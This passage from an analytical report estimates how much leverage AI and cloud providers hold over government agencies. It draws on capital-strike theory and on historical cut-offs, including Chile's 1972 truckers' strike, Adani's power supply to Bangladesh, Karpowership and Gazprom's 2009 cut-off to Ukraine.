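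Truman's threat carried leverage because he had no revenue to lose and the French had no other supplier. A cloud company that wants to keep its other government customers has less leverage. Switching off an AI service can also do serious damage within hours, so it is more likely to provoke a strong response than the landlord's slow pressure. Gradually degrading the service would be closer to the landlord's method.

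Governments may therefore be most vulnerable before they announce a policy. A quiet warning to a minister who is still drafting a levy is easy to make and deny, and the minister can drop the idea without visibly retreating.

### Chokepoints and the provider's home government

A provider's threat to a foreign ministry can also involve the provider's own government. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) studies networks such as SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. New members tend to join the hub with the most connections, because it is more useful to them and its operator has learned more from its traffic. Leaving is hard because a bank has to persuade its partners to move too.

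Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over one can watch its traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs domestic institutions that can give the orders. Farrell and Newman judged that the United States and its allies could do both to users of financial messaging, but that on the internet the United States could only watch, because it had no institutions for cutting other states off. The June 2026 directive did cut foreigners off from two AI models, though on a disputed legal basis.

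In this theory, the state exercises power through the company. A ministry estimating p should therefore consider what the provider's home government would do. If the US government also disliked the levy, it might shield an American provider from retaliation, making the threat more credible. If it valued the ministry's country as an ally, it might tell the provider to keep the tax system running.

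AI models fit the theory less well than payment networks do. Farrell and Newman make an exception for goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network. An agency gains little from using the same language model as other agencies, and it can change models without persuading others to switch. Chips are harder to replace. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that changing chips may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even when an equivalent chip is available.

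### Losses and threats that the calculation misses

Some losses, such as deaths caused by an outage at an ambulance service, can't sensibly be given a price. Multiplying them by a probability of 0.3 and comparing the result with a levy is a poor way to decide. The government can instead set a maximum outage, say ten minutes, and treat the service as exposed if its fallback takes longer than that to start.

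Ministers also have their own political losses to consider. Voters notice when tax refunds stop but seldom notice when a levy is dropped from a draft budget, so a minister may concede even though refusing would do the state less harm. Another might refuse despite great harm to the state, because giving in to a foreign company would be humiliating.

Dependence can grow without a new contract. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraining its development will grow, and classes this dependence as difficult to reverse. Barnett is writing about governments that want to restrain dangerous AI, but the same growth would raise L for a ministry facing a supplier, so an estimate of L from two years ago is probably too low.

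A provider of several services can threaten to withdraw them all at once. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model a dominant country whose power comes from joining threats across separate relationships. A company that hosts a government's tax system and supplies its office software could likewise threaten to withdraw both over a single levy. The government would lose at least as much as from the two stoppages separately, and could lose more if both fallbacks relied on the same staff. Stopping the second service might add less to the company's costs, because stopping the first would already have frightened its other customers.

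Several providers may also act alike without agreeing to. A levy on cloud companies gives them all the same reason to object, and one order from Washington could bind all the American ones. Suppose the ministry's stronger fallback runs on a second American cloud, which has a one-in-four chance of stopping too and leaving the ministry with nothing for 90 days. The expected L then rises from $138m to about $554m. A fallback is worth much more if its supplier has a different owner, a different home government and no stake in the same dispute.

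A minister who shelves a levy without hearing any threat is responding to structural power, the influence a firm has because the state depends on what it does. The calculation still applies, but with the minister's private guesses in place of p and L. If L is actually $610m and the minister believes it is $1,800m, the ministry gives up a levy it could have afforded to defend. The provider spends nothing and may not know that it influenced the decision.

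### If one firm were far ahead

The estimate so far assumes that the ministry could eventually replace its provider. If one firm were so far ahead that no other could fully replace it, the losses would have no fixed end date. The state could usually fall back on the second-best system, though, so it would lose only the difference between the two until a competitor caught up.

The length of a provider's lead matters as much as its size. Suppose, in the tax example, that the next-best system restores 90 per cent of the value after one day. If a competitor closes the remaining gap by day 60, L is $138m, as before. If that takes two years, L is $1,478m and conceding is again the cheaper option, even though the gap is only a tenth of the value.

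Economies of scale are one reason to expect a long lead. Akimitsu cites the economists Korinek and Vipra, who argue that the advantages of size in computing power, data and talent push the market for large models towards concentration. Automated research could also lengthen a lead. Barnett warns that models able to do AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without large new training runs. A firm that kept such a model to itself could use it to build the next one while its competitors had nothing to copy. But competitors are trying to automate their research too, so faster progress at the leading firm might not lengthen its lead.

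Measured by current use, the market is far from having one dominant firm. Akimitsu measures each layer of the industry with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, as it would with roughly nine firms of equal size, and cloud computing scores 1,410, as it would with about seven. These figures describe what customers use, but a ministry needs to know whether the second-best model can do its hardest task. They also leave out models that companies have built but not released.

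*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) makes the strongest claims against AI developers having a lasting lead. Training data comes largely from the public internet, the main techniques are in published reports, and the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading American reasoning model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6m. Grogan concludes that training large models gives no lasting advantage, and that a government holding a model's weights (its trained parameters) has something no vendor can withdraw.

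The conclusion about weights is sound. The claim that open-weight models have reached the frontier is too strong, because the best ones were still some months behind the leading closed models in December 2026. The DeepSeek figure also excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

Better methods help followers as well. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a competitor could match a two-year-old model with about a ninth of the original computing power. But the leader benefits from the same methods, so competitors may come to need little computing power to match an old model and still be unable to match the newest one.

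Even a dominant model developer would have its own suppliers. On Akimitsu's index, the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because one company makes them all. A government with authority over those suppliers, or over the developer itself, could put pressure on the developer in return. Most governments have no such authority, so a dominant developer would worry a small importing country much more than it would worry the US government.

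The evidence makes a permanent lead by one provider unlikely enough that most agencies should plan for a lead of months on particular tasks. A model six months behind the best may work just as well for meeting notes but be a serious handicap for cyber defence. An agency can estimate the gap on its own tasks by running its own test questions on the second-best model every quarter and noting how long ago the leading model first reached the same score.

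## Testing the estimate against capital strikes

In the leverage estimate, the finance ministry receives an explicit demand. Governments are far more used to implicit pressure, in which firms hold back investment, credit or production and ministers change their plans. Political scientists call this a capital strike, whether the firms act together or separately. Their research can be used to test the estimate's claims that a government may give in before anyone threatens it and that a firm's power to refuse depends on how much it would lose by refusing.

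### How investment presses a government without a threat

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki described the mechanism in a 1943 essay, which Portside has republished. Where a government leaves employment to the market, the number of jobs depends largely on business confidence. When confidence falls, firms invest less, and output and employment fall. Kalecki concluded that governments avoid whatever might unsettle business, which gives business owners indirect control over policy.

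A government can escape some of this control by creating jobs through its own spending, and Kalecki thought business leaders opposed such spending partly for that reason. *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (Sawyer, 2023), an assessment of Kalecki's essay after eighty years, also stresses that public spending could secure full employment and that business and finance would resist it. A ministry's own alternative to an AI provider would be a fallback much as public spending was, so a ministry that starts building one should expect the provider to lobby against it.

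In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that businesses can pressure governments without intending to. A firm may cancel a planned factory after a new pollution rule only because it expects lower profits, but workers still lose jobs and voters still blame the government. Lindblom called the market a prison because this punishment is automatic, so governments abandon many reforms before anyone campaigns against them.

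The sociologist Fred Block's "The Ruling Class Does Not Rule" (1977) argues that officials protect business confidence without companies having to instruct them, because they need a healthy economy to raise taxes, borrow and win elections. They therefore try to avoid a capital strike before it happens. Block expected this restraint to weaken in wars, when the state directs much of the economy, and in depressions, when investment is already so low that firms have little left to withdraw. Similarly, an AI provider that has already switched off a service has little left to threaten the government with.

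### Taxing profits without losing investment

Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein tested the theory with a formal model in "Structural Dependence of the State on Capital" (1988). In their model, owners divide profits between investing and consuming, and the government taxes only what they consume. They found that the government could then shift almost any amount of consumption from owners to wage earners without reducing investment.

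As a simplified example, suppose an owner has $100 of profit and can invest it for a year at 10 per cent. With a 40 per cent tax on money taken out of the firm, the owner keeps $60 by taking it out now, or $66 by investing it first and taking out $110 a year later. The reward for waiting is still 10 per cent because the tax reduces both amounts by the same proportion. An ordinary 40 per cent tax on each year's profits would cut the reward to 6 per cent.

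The result changes if the owner expects the tax to rise. When the rate is t₁ this year and t₂ next year, each dollar the owner could keep today becomes

(1 + r) × (1 − t₂) / (1 − t₁)

where r is the return on investment. If the tax is 20 per cent now and will be 40 per cent next year, the owner can keep $80 today or $66 next year, and will take the money out. Once the higher rate is in force and looks permanent, investing pays 10 per cent again.

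Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that a state depends on investors much more while they are expecting a policy than after it has taken effect. If a finance ministry is planning a levy, the period of expectation runs from the first rumour to the day the levy starts. The ministry can shorten this period by backdating the levy to the day of the announcement.

The model is less reassuring for a small country that buys from a foreign cloud company. Its government cannot tax what shareholders in California take out of the company, so it must tax local sales or profits, which does lower the return on investing there. The company can also build its next data centre in a neighbouring country, an option the model omits because it considers only a domestic choice between investing and consuming.

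### Evidence from the financial crisis

In *Capital Strikes as a Corporate Political Strategy*, Young, Banerjee and Schwartz (2018) studied policymaking in the Obama administration to explain why popular reforms fell short. After the crash of 2008, firms held back investment mostly because of market conditions. They argue that business leaders then offered to invest again in exchange for concessions. Congress and regulators left higher capital requirements and limits on bank size out of the 2010 financial reform or weakened them later.

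*When Capitalists Go on Strike* (Jacobin, 2017), a popular account by the same researchers, lists the forms a capital strike can take: layoffs, moving jobs or money abroad, refusing loans, or just a credible threat of these. They argue that control over investment explains more than campaign donations and lobbying do. One presidency isn't enough to settle this, because firms invest little in a recession whoever is in office, and the banks that held back credit were also lobbying hard.

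"Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States" (Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, 2014) gives better evidence by comparing two countries in the same crisis. In October 2008 both governments wanted all their large banks to accept public capital, so that taking it would not mark a bank as weak. HSBC, which earned most of its revenue outside Britain, refused. The British government had to drop its industry-wide plan and put its money into the weaker banks.

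The US Treasury made the same demand of nine large banks, and even the healthy ones accepted. Culpepper explains in *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US have a better bank bailout than the UK* that these banks depended too much on the American market to defy its regulators. Because the scheme included healthy banks, American taxpayers shared some of the gains when the banks recovered.

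The two countries differed in other ways, including the officials who negotiated, but the finding supports the estimate's focus on what a provider would lose. It also suggests measuring that loss more broadly, because the ministry's contract matters less than the share of the provider's future income that the government can affect through regulation, taxes and market access. A country where a cloud company earns 1 per cent of its revenue is in the position Britain was in with HSBC, while the European Union, if its members acted together, would be closer to the American position.

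The political scientists Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson object that a government can't learn which policy to choose from the prospect of lost investment. A minister who fears losing data centres still has to find out which clause of a bill the companies dislike, and usually does so from lobbyists. Woll (2016), in *Politics in the Interest of Capital*, replies by comparing bank rescues in four European countries. Banks were strongest when they took no collective action, because their failure to organise a rescue left the government to arrange and pay for one. Woll also cites research that found almost no relationship between money spent and policy change in nearly a hundred randomly chosen American policy disputes.

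Woll's explanation fits bank rescues better than ordinary legislation. When a bank is days from collapse, the banks' inaction leaves a government almost no choice, whereas a ministry drafting a levy has many options and lobbying probably affects which one it chooses. Woll does support one assumption of the estimate, because the banks' power depended on what officials believed about them.

### Chile's truck owners in October 1972

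Chile under Salvador Allende, the socialist president elected in 1970, faced both a slow squeeze on credit and a sudden loss of transport. *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975), a staff report of the US Senate's Church Committee, reports that short-term American commercial credit fell from around $300m under the previous president to around $30m in 1972, for a mixture of economic and political reasons. Chile could no longer buy enough spare parts, and by late 1972 almost a third of the diesel trucks at the Chuquicamata copper mine stood idle, along with a third of the state's buses. American analysts had predicted in February 1971 that economic sanctions would hurt Chile eventually but not at once.

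The truck owners' stoppage did damage within days. It began in the remote southern province of Aysén, where the government planned a state transport system. According to *Chile*, an anthology on the Allende years, most of the strikers owned only one or two trucks and feared the new state agency. La Tercera's *El Paro del Gremio de los Camioneros. Chile 1972* counts 165 unions, 40,000 members and 56,000 vehicles in their national confederation. On 11 October the owners took their trucks off the roads.

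*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2012) recounts how the owners refused to carry food, fuel and raw materials and blocked roads to stop others from carrying them. Shopkeepers and professional associations joined them. The demands grew into a national list, the *Pliego de Chile*, which Allende refused, saying that accepting it would surrender powers the constitution gave to the government. The opposition already had larger aims. *El paro de octubre* (CEP, 2022), a chronicle drawn from Chilean newspapers, records that on 1 September a senator called on Allende to resign. *Allende breaks off strike talks* (1972), a Reuters dispatch in The Press, reported that Allende ended talks on 28 October because even a revised list was political.

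By then the government had put 21 of Chile's 25 provinces under military control and was requisitioning trucks and businesses. It also used a communications network that it had been building for Project Cybersyn, a system designed with the British consultant Stafford Beer to help manage nationalised industry by computer. The working part of the system was this network of telex machines, which sent typed messages between factories and government offices.

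Fernando Flores, the official behind the project, set up a command centre in the presidential palace and others for needs such as transport, energy and food. Factories and local offices used telex to report shortages, blocked roads and available trucks. Officials compared the reports, decided which deliveries mattered most, and sent back instructions by telex. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day.

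The stoppage ended on 5 November, after 25 days. The Press' *Chile's costly strike over* (1972), another Reuters dispatch, reports at least seven deaths and serious shortages in the cities. Allende had put the cost at more than US$100m by late October. The government agreed to drop legal action against the leaders, return what it had requisitioned and take no reprisals. Observers said these terms were almost identical to an offer Allende had made two days into the strike.

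Under the written terms, the owners gained almost nothing by holding out for three more weeks. But Allende had also brought three senior officers into the cabinet, and one of them, General Carlos Prats, negotiated the settlement as interior minister. If an estimate of C, the cost of conceding, counted only the written terms, it would leave out the army's new place in the government.

The owners could hold out partly because they had outside funding. The Church Committee's staff found general agreement that union funds could not have sustained the strike. The American body that approved covert operations authorised no money for the strikers, but a private group supported by the CIA gave them $2,800. The staff could not establish how much more reached them through opposition parties. Medina writes of substantial American funding, which may be right but goes further than the Senate evidence.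 An assessor should also ask whether another state or a group of allied companies would cover an AI provider's losses during a stoppage.

The truck owners struck again in July 1973 and stayed out until the military coup of 11 September. According to *Chile*, this strike caused much more serious problems because businesses had not rebuilt the stocks they used up the previous October. Similarly, an agency that gets through one outage on overtime and stored supplies is less able to handle another soon after.

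### Did the telex network break the strike?

The most repeated claim about the network is that it let the government use 200 loyal trucks to offset 40,000 striking truckers. In an earlier article, Medina attributes this to an interview with Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at the state development corporation, so it rests on one official's recollection. The 40,000 were also truck owners, who together had more than 40,000 trucks. People who used the network agreed that it helped the government survive, but many of them had also helped build or run it.

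Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, checked the claim against monthly output in twenty industrial sectors. The strike cut total industrial output by about 9 per cent. Edwards modelled how far the loss of trucking should have reduced each sector's output and compared this with actual output. The four sectors the government had chosen to protect did better than predicted by an average of 17 index points.

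That result is suggestive but weak. Four sectors picked at random would differ from the rest by at least as much about one time in ten. The protection was also concentrated in sectors with state ownership, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so it can't all be due to the telex machines. Food and drink, which needed coordination most, got no measurable protection.

Cybersyn's futuristic control room, for which the project is often remembered, was not finished until December 1972, after the strike. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes on Medina's book, argues that the government did not use the project's software during the strike either, and that telegrams would have worked as well as the network. On this reading, the network gave the government time and a better bargaining position, and a political compromise ended the strike. This fits the settlement and Edwards's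 figures better than the claim that a computer defeated the truckers.

The episode supports the estimate's emphasis on fallbacks. A simple messaging system that was already installed helped officials ration what they had left, but it helped least where supply was most complicated. So an agency that tests its fallback on a simple task like meeting notes will learn little about whether it can keep benefit payments running.

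### AI companies holding back investment and releases

An AI company can pressure a government without cutting off an existing service, by holding back a data centre or a new model. In most of the known cases from 2025, the company made no open demand. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under terms that denied a licence to people and companies based in the European Union, though Europeans could still use products that others built on the models. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation for a similar restriction in 2024.

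In September 2025, Apple came closer to explicitly linking a delayed service to a political demand. It called for the repeal of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which requires it to open device features to competitors, and blamed the act for delaying an AI translation feature in Europe. Apple released the feature there in December while the act was still in force. Losing a translation feature for a few months gave European officials little reason to repeal a major law.

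In the same month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. California's attorney general allowed the restructuring in October, with conditions, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had told the attorney general that the company would not threaten to leave. Outsiders can't tell whether the possibility of losing OpenAI affected the decision. If Block is right, it could have done so without anybody mentioning it.

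Such pressure may grow. Barnett expects AI companies to gain economic and political power, and investors to commit large sums on the assumption that models will keep improving. A government that counts on data-centre construction for growth would then have its own reasons not to unsettle the companies. But Barnett classes company influence as reversible, and gives examples of lobbying and persuasion rather than withheld investment.

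For a single ministry, a cancelled project is usually a much smaller danger than a stoppage. Suppose a company cancels a data centre that would have brought in $25m a year in tax for twenty years. The total loss is $500m, but it starts only after the building would have opened, and another company may take over the site. A stoppage of the tax system with no fallback, at $20m a day, would cost as much in 25 days.

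The timing of leverage also differs. A company planning a data centre has the most leverage over the government before construction begins. Afterwards it can't move the building or the power connection, so leverage shifts to the government, which the economist Raymond Vernon called the obsolescing bargain. The company regains some leverage whenever it must decide whether to refill the building with new chips. With a running service, by contrast, the provider gains leverage after the purchase because of hold-up.

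Delaying a model falls between the two. Agencies keep the version they have, so the harm grows only with the length of the delay. Meanwhile, the company loses sales in that country.

Stopping a running service is easier to attribute than a decision not to invest, because every user can see the stoppage and the provider has to explain it. A cancelled data centre could be the result of power prices, interest rates or a shortage of chips, and the company may have had several reasons. A stoppage therefore gives a government better grounds to retaliate, as Chile did when it seized trucks. If a company has only decided not to build, the government also has no equipment to seize.

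An official who suspects that a company is delaying an investment or a model to influence a bill can look at how it behaves in other countries. If high power prices are the reason for the delay, for example, the company should also be delaying projects in other countries where power is expensive, including those with no such bill. If it is going ahead in all of those countries, the official can ask it to put its conditions in writing.

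## Testing it against electricity, gas and telephone cut-offs

Suppliers of electricity, gas and telephone service sometimes cut off states openly, with a stated demand and a date. Unlike most capital strikes, these disputes show how much a stoppage hurts, how long the state would need to replace the supply, and what the supplier loses by stopping. Every case below involves a cut-off or an announced deadline for one, so the cases cannot show how often governments give way to unspoken threats.

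### Adani Power and Bangladesh

Adani Power, an Indian company, built a 1,600-megawatt coal plant at Godda in eastern India to sell all its electricity to Bangladesh. The plant meets nearly a tenth of the country's needs, according to Business Recorder's *Bangladesh court halts arbitration with India’s Adani Power over dues* (2025). The 25-year contract dates from 2017, when Sheikh Hasina was prime minister. Hasina fled in August 2024 after deadly protests, and a caretaker government inherited the contract and large unpaid bills.

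On 27 October 2024 Adani wrote that it would suspend Bangladesh's electricity supply on the 31st unless the country paid, as Business Today's *Adani halves power supply to Bangladesh over $846 million in outstanding bills* (2024) reports. On the night of the 31st, output from Adani's plant fell from about 1,500 megawatts to 700, and the country was more than 1,600 megawatts short, according to NewsBase's *India’s Adani Power halves electricity supply to Bangladesh citing unpaid bills*. Adani's cut was about 800 megawatts, so about half of the shortfall had other causes. The state power board ran other plants to fill part of the gap.

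Adani's electricity supply to Bangladesh fell further even after Bangladesh sped up its payments. Bangladesh opened a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) for $170m, and Adani lifted a payment deadline of 7 November. The Daily Star's *Payment dispute* (2024) reports that supply still fell to about 520 megawatts late that day. Adani was under pressure from its own lenders, and Bloomberg's *Bangladesh Faces Reduced Power Supplies Even After Adani Payment* (2024) reports that the company put off a complete halt while it talked to them. An assessor who looks only at a provider's own finances could miss a cut-off that results from pressure by its creditors.

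Winter then reduced Bangladesh's need for electricity, and within a month the plant's unused capacity had become a problem for Adani. Bangladesh told Adani to keep supplying only half, and in November the plant ran at under 42 per cent of capacity. According to Dawn's *Bangladesh halves power buying from India's Adani amid payment dispute* (2024), Adani asked when normal purchases would resume and got no definite answer. The government also pressed for a lower price, since Adani charged 14.87 taka a unit against an average of 9.57 for all Indian suppliers.

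The company had little to lose from the original cut, which also saved it the cost of the coal. Bangladesh provided almost 15 per cent of its revenue in the 2024 financial year, but the unpaid bills came to about 96 per cent of a year's sales there, according to the Indian broker Zerodha's *The Adani-Bangladesh saga* (2024). The invented finance ministry pays its cloud bill on time, so a company that cut it off over a levy would lose income. Payment disputes therefore make threats to cut off service look more credible than they would usually be in a dispute over policy.

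Adani threatened a complete suspension a year later. Daily Observer's *Adani warns of power cut from Nov 11 over $496m dues* (2025) quotes the company's letter of 31 October 2025, which gave Bangladesh until 10 November. The two sides agreed on only $262m of the debt, and Adani claimed a contractual right to suspend supply over that part, according to Bonik Barta. The government promised to pay half of the arrears immediately to keep the power on. The two sides had also agreed to arbitrate the billing dispute in Singapore, but on 19 November Bangladesh's High Court halted the arbitration until a committee investigating the contract had reported. The court could delay Adani's claim for money, but it could not force a plant in India to keep running.

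In 2026 it became harder to tell why supply was falling. By June Adani said that Bangladesh had paid off much of the debt. Supply dropped again from mid-August. In its first explanation, on 2 September, the company blamed congested railways and limits on loading coal, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin (2026). Sangbad Pratidin (2026), an Indian newspaper, also linked the reduction to unpaid bills. A second drop, in late November, had a clearer cause. Adani shut one of the two units for 25 days of maintenance, which the power board had agreed to a month earlier, according to 24 Live Newspaper (2026).

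On 30 November Bangladesh's power minister, Iqbal Hassan Mahmood Tuku, explained why the government, by then an elected one, would not confront Adani. "If I take a hard line with Adani and it cuts supplies," he said, the country would be 1,200 megawatts short. *Bangladesh faces 1,200MW shortfall if Adani halts supplies* (2026) mentions no new threat from Adani. This is an example of structural power, which ministers rarely describe in public.

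A rough calculation suggests that Tuku was being cautious. Naya Diganta (2026) reports that a national review committee estimates the contract's terms will cost Bangladesh about $10bn extra over 25 years, or $400m a year. If each missing kilowatt-hour costs the economy 50 cents, about four times Adani's price, losing 1,200 megawatts around the clock would cost about $14m a day, or $11m after subtracting what Bangladesh would no longer owe Adani. If taking a hard line removed the whole extra cost, a year's savings would make up for about five weeks of lost supply.

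But the hard line might fail, and the blackout might last much longer than five weeks. The calculation also leaves out two things Tuku mentioned: a state guarantee behind the contract, which could affect how much the country can borrow, and the fierce public criticism that follows even a half-hour power cut.

### Karpowership in Guinea-Bissau and Sierra Leone

Karpowership, a Turkish company, sells countries electricity from floating power plants moored off their coasts. According to its website, the company has supplied all of Guinea-Bissau's electricity since a 2019 deal. On 17 October 2023, Karpowership stopped supplying the capital over a debt of at least $15m. NewsBase's *Karpowership cuts power to Guinea-Bissau capital over unpaid bill* reports that some public hospitals used generators for surgery and that state radio went off the air.

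The economy minister promised to pay most of the bill within 15 days. Daily Sabah's *Turkish firm restores power to Bissau as govt resumes debt payment* (2023) reports that power returned after a day and a half, once the government had paid $6m. Karpowership said its fuel suppliers had stopped work because of the long delay in payment. The government could perhaps have seized the ship, which was in its waters, but it would still have needed a fuel supplier.

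Sierra Leone's dispute lasted much longer. Karpowership cut supply to Freetown, the capital, in September 2023 over a debt of about $40m. The energy minister blamed a subsidy that covered more than half the price of the ship's electricity, as Daily Maverick's *Sierra Leone hit by power cuts after Turkish power ship switches off* (2023) reports. The currency had also lost 37 per cent of its value against the dollar in about five months, according to African Business' *Sierra Leone blackouts cast doubt on power ships* (2023). The cut-off did not relieve the government's shortage of money.

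By April 2024 the company was supplying 6 megawatts instead of 60 and said it was waiting for $48m. A doctor at the main children's hospital said at least one infant had died because of the blackout, Africa Housing News (2024) reports. The government then paid $17m, and power came back. The energy minister resigned and the president took over the ministry, according to Bloomberg's *Sierra Leone Capital Gets Power Back After Karpowership Payment* (2024).

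Karpowership reduced supply again in June 2025, from 50 megawatts to 6, about two weeks after a formal notice demanding at least 30 per cent of the arrears. *Power Cannot Run on Promises* (Kef, 2025) repeats the company's statement that 6 megawatts was enough for hospitals, schools and water pumps. But the article reads much like the press release it is based on, and hospitals had struggled on the same 6 megawatts the year before. A partial cut spares essential users only if the local grid can send them the remaining power. *Energy Ministry and Karpowership Extend Power Supply Agreement* (Williams, 2025) reports that the two sides restructured the debt and extended the contract by a year on 1 July.

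### Gazprom and Ukraine in January 2009

Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter, and Naftogaz, Ukraine's state gas company, began 2009 without a contract. They disagreed about late-payment penalties, the new price and the fee for carrying Russian gas across Ukraine. On 1 January Gazprom stopped supplying Ukraine but kept sending gas through it to the rest of Europe. It then accused Ukraine of taking some of that gas, which Ukraine denied. From 7 to 20 January no Russian gas crossed Ukraine.

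Ukraine coped fairly well because it had large stores of gas in the west and could reverse its pipelines to supply the east. Bulgaria and Slovakia, which had no part in the dispute, suffered more because they had few other sources of gas. Gazprom also lost money, more than $1bn according to Russian officials, because most of its European exports went through Ukraine.

Under the settlement, Ukraine signed a ten-year contract, and the price it paid for gas rose from $179.50 per thousand cubic metres in 2008 to $360 in the first quarter of 2009, though it fell later that year. Stored gas had helped Ukraine withstand the cut-off, but with no other supplier it still accepted much worse terms.

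In a study published the following month, Simon Pirani, Jonathan Stern and Katja Yafimava of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies saw mainly commercial motives. But in April 2010 Russia agreed to reduce Ukraine's gas price by up to $100, and Ukraine extended the Russian navy's lease in Sevastopol by 25 years beyond 2017. The 2009 cut-off had been about money, but it helped create a debt that Russia could later exchange for the lease extension.

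### American wiretaps and Nigerian banking codes

A state can also lose a service because its own offices pay late. In January 2008 the US Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FBI handled money for undercover cases and telephone surveillance. Of 990 surveillance bills at five field offices, the FBI had paid more than half late. In response, telephone companies had disconnected lines that carried intercepted calls to investigators, and the FBI had lost evidence. One of the interrupted wiretaps was under an order from the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance.

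Few customers have stronger legal powers than the FBI, yet telephone companies disconnected its wiretaps. Court orders obliged the companies to help with the wiretaps, though the law also entitled them to reasonable expenses. The disconnections seem to have been routine billing decisions, and the companies asked for no change of policy. Governments that use an AI service would benefit from knowing who pays the invoice and what the provider's software does automatically when a payment is late.

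Nigerian regulators stopped a cut-off before it began. Many Nigerians without smartphones bank by typing short codes into their phones. In March 2021 the mobile operators announced they would withdraw these codes from the banks within days, over about ₦42bn (roughly $100m) in unpaid fees. Most of the banks were private, so the state was acting as a regulator responsible for the public's access to money, not as the customer.

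The communications minister intervened, and the operators postponed the suspension. The Nigerian Communications Commission licensed the operators and the central bank licensed the banks, so the two regulators had authority over both sides. They also dealt with the cause of the dispute, a charge for each banking session that neither side accepted. From 16 March they replaced it with a flat fee of ₦6.98 per transaction, which the banks collected from customers for the operators. The regulators left the old debt to a separate repayment plan.

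That plan worked badly, and by late 2024 the operators were claiming around ₦250bn. The regulators set new payment deadlines that December. In January 2025 the commission, which had helped to prevent a suspension in 2021, named nine banks that had still not complied and said the operators could disconnect those banks' codes on the 27th. Preventing the 2021 suspension protected customers, but it also took away the operators' main means of getting paid.

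### What the suppliers wanted and what they got

The table puts the disputes side by side. The replacement times are estimates, because none of the states had to replace its supplier completely.

| Dispute | Demand | Harm | Replacement time | Supplier's own loss | State's counter-powers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adani and Bangladesh, from 2024 | Overdue bills, about $850m at first | Half to two-thirds of a plant that meets a tenth of national needs | Hours for part of it, years for a new plant | Small while bills went unpaid, larger once Bangladesh bought less | Buying less, domestic courts | Part payments; price still in dispute |
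| Karpowership and Guinea-Bissau, 2023 | At least $15m | The capital's whole supply | Probably months | Little, since bills went unpaid | Authority over the port | $6m paid, power back in 1.5 days |
| Karpowership and Sierra Leone, 2023 to 2025 | $40m to $48m | Up to 90 per cent of the ship's supply | Probably months | Little, since bills went unpaid | Authority over the port | Part payment, another cut, then a new contract |
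| Gazprom and Ukraine, 2009 | Penalties and a higher price | All Russian gas, mostly covered from storage | Years, with months of gas in store | More than $1bn | Control of the transit pipelines | Ten-year contract at a higher price |
| US carriers and the FBI, audited 2008 | Overdue bills | Lost evidence, amount unknown | Until payment | Negligible | Court orders | Audit criticised the FBI's payments |
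| Nigerian operators and banks, 2021 | About ₦42bn | None, as the cut-off did not happen | Not tested | Fees the banks were not paying anyway | Licences on both sides | New fee, but the debt grew |

The supplier asked for money in every case. None of the private companies demanded a new law or the end of an investigation, although a dispute over price can come close to a dispute over policy when the price depends on a contract that the government wants to overturn. This is weak evidence against the expectation that private providers will use cut-offs to change laws, because a quiet threat that worked would not be in the table.

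The suppliers also settled for much less than they asked for. Karpowership restored power in return for $6m of $15m in Guinea-Bissau and $17m of $48m in Sierra Leone, and in 2025 it asked for 30 per cent. Bangladesh avoided a full suspension in 2025 by promising to pay half. A debt is easier to divide than a policy demand, which a minister may find humiliating to meet even in part.

Partial electricity cuts were more common than full ones. Adani halved its supply before reducing it further, and Karpowership twice left Freetown with 6 megawatts, though Reuters and Bloomberg disagree about whether the first cut there was complete. Only Guinea-Bissau's capital lost all its power. Gazprom and the American carriers stopped the affected supply entirely. There are too few cases for the count to mean much, but suppliers have an obvious reason to prefer a partial cut, which saves fuel and hurts the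 customer while leaving the supplier able to threaten a deeper one.

Gazprom is the only supplier here that took its orders from a government, so the table can't show what difference state ownership makes. Its later behaviour suggests that state ownership matters, though. In April 2022 Gazprom stopped gas to Poland and Bulgaria because they refused to pay in roubles, which a decree by President Putin required. This was formally a payment dispute, but the decree was Russia's response to Western sanctions. A state-owned supplier can accept a loss for political reasons when private shareholders would object, and its government can make a commercial debt part of a diplomatic bargain. India's government helped Adani in a smaller way by changing the country's rules on exported power, but nothing published suggests that it ordered the cuts.

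Governments' powers to counter a cut-off worked best when the supplier was under their jurisdiction. Nigeria's regulators could take away licences, and the US government could order power companies to keep selling to California in the winter of 2000 and 2001. Bangladesh could only buy less and delay Adani's claim in court. Most governments would be in Bangladesh's position with an American AI provider.

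### How computing differs from a power plant

When Adani halved its supply, it had nowhere else to send the electricity, because the Godda plant was built to serve Bangladesh's grid alone. India had changed its rules that August, a week after Hasina fled. According to AJOT's *India changes power export rules in potential gain for Adani*, such a plant may now get a connection to the Indian grid if its foreign customer defaults or keeps buying less. Even with permission, someone has to build the line. Karpowership can tow a ship to another country, which is quicker than building a line but still requires a new contract, a mooring and a connection on shore.

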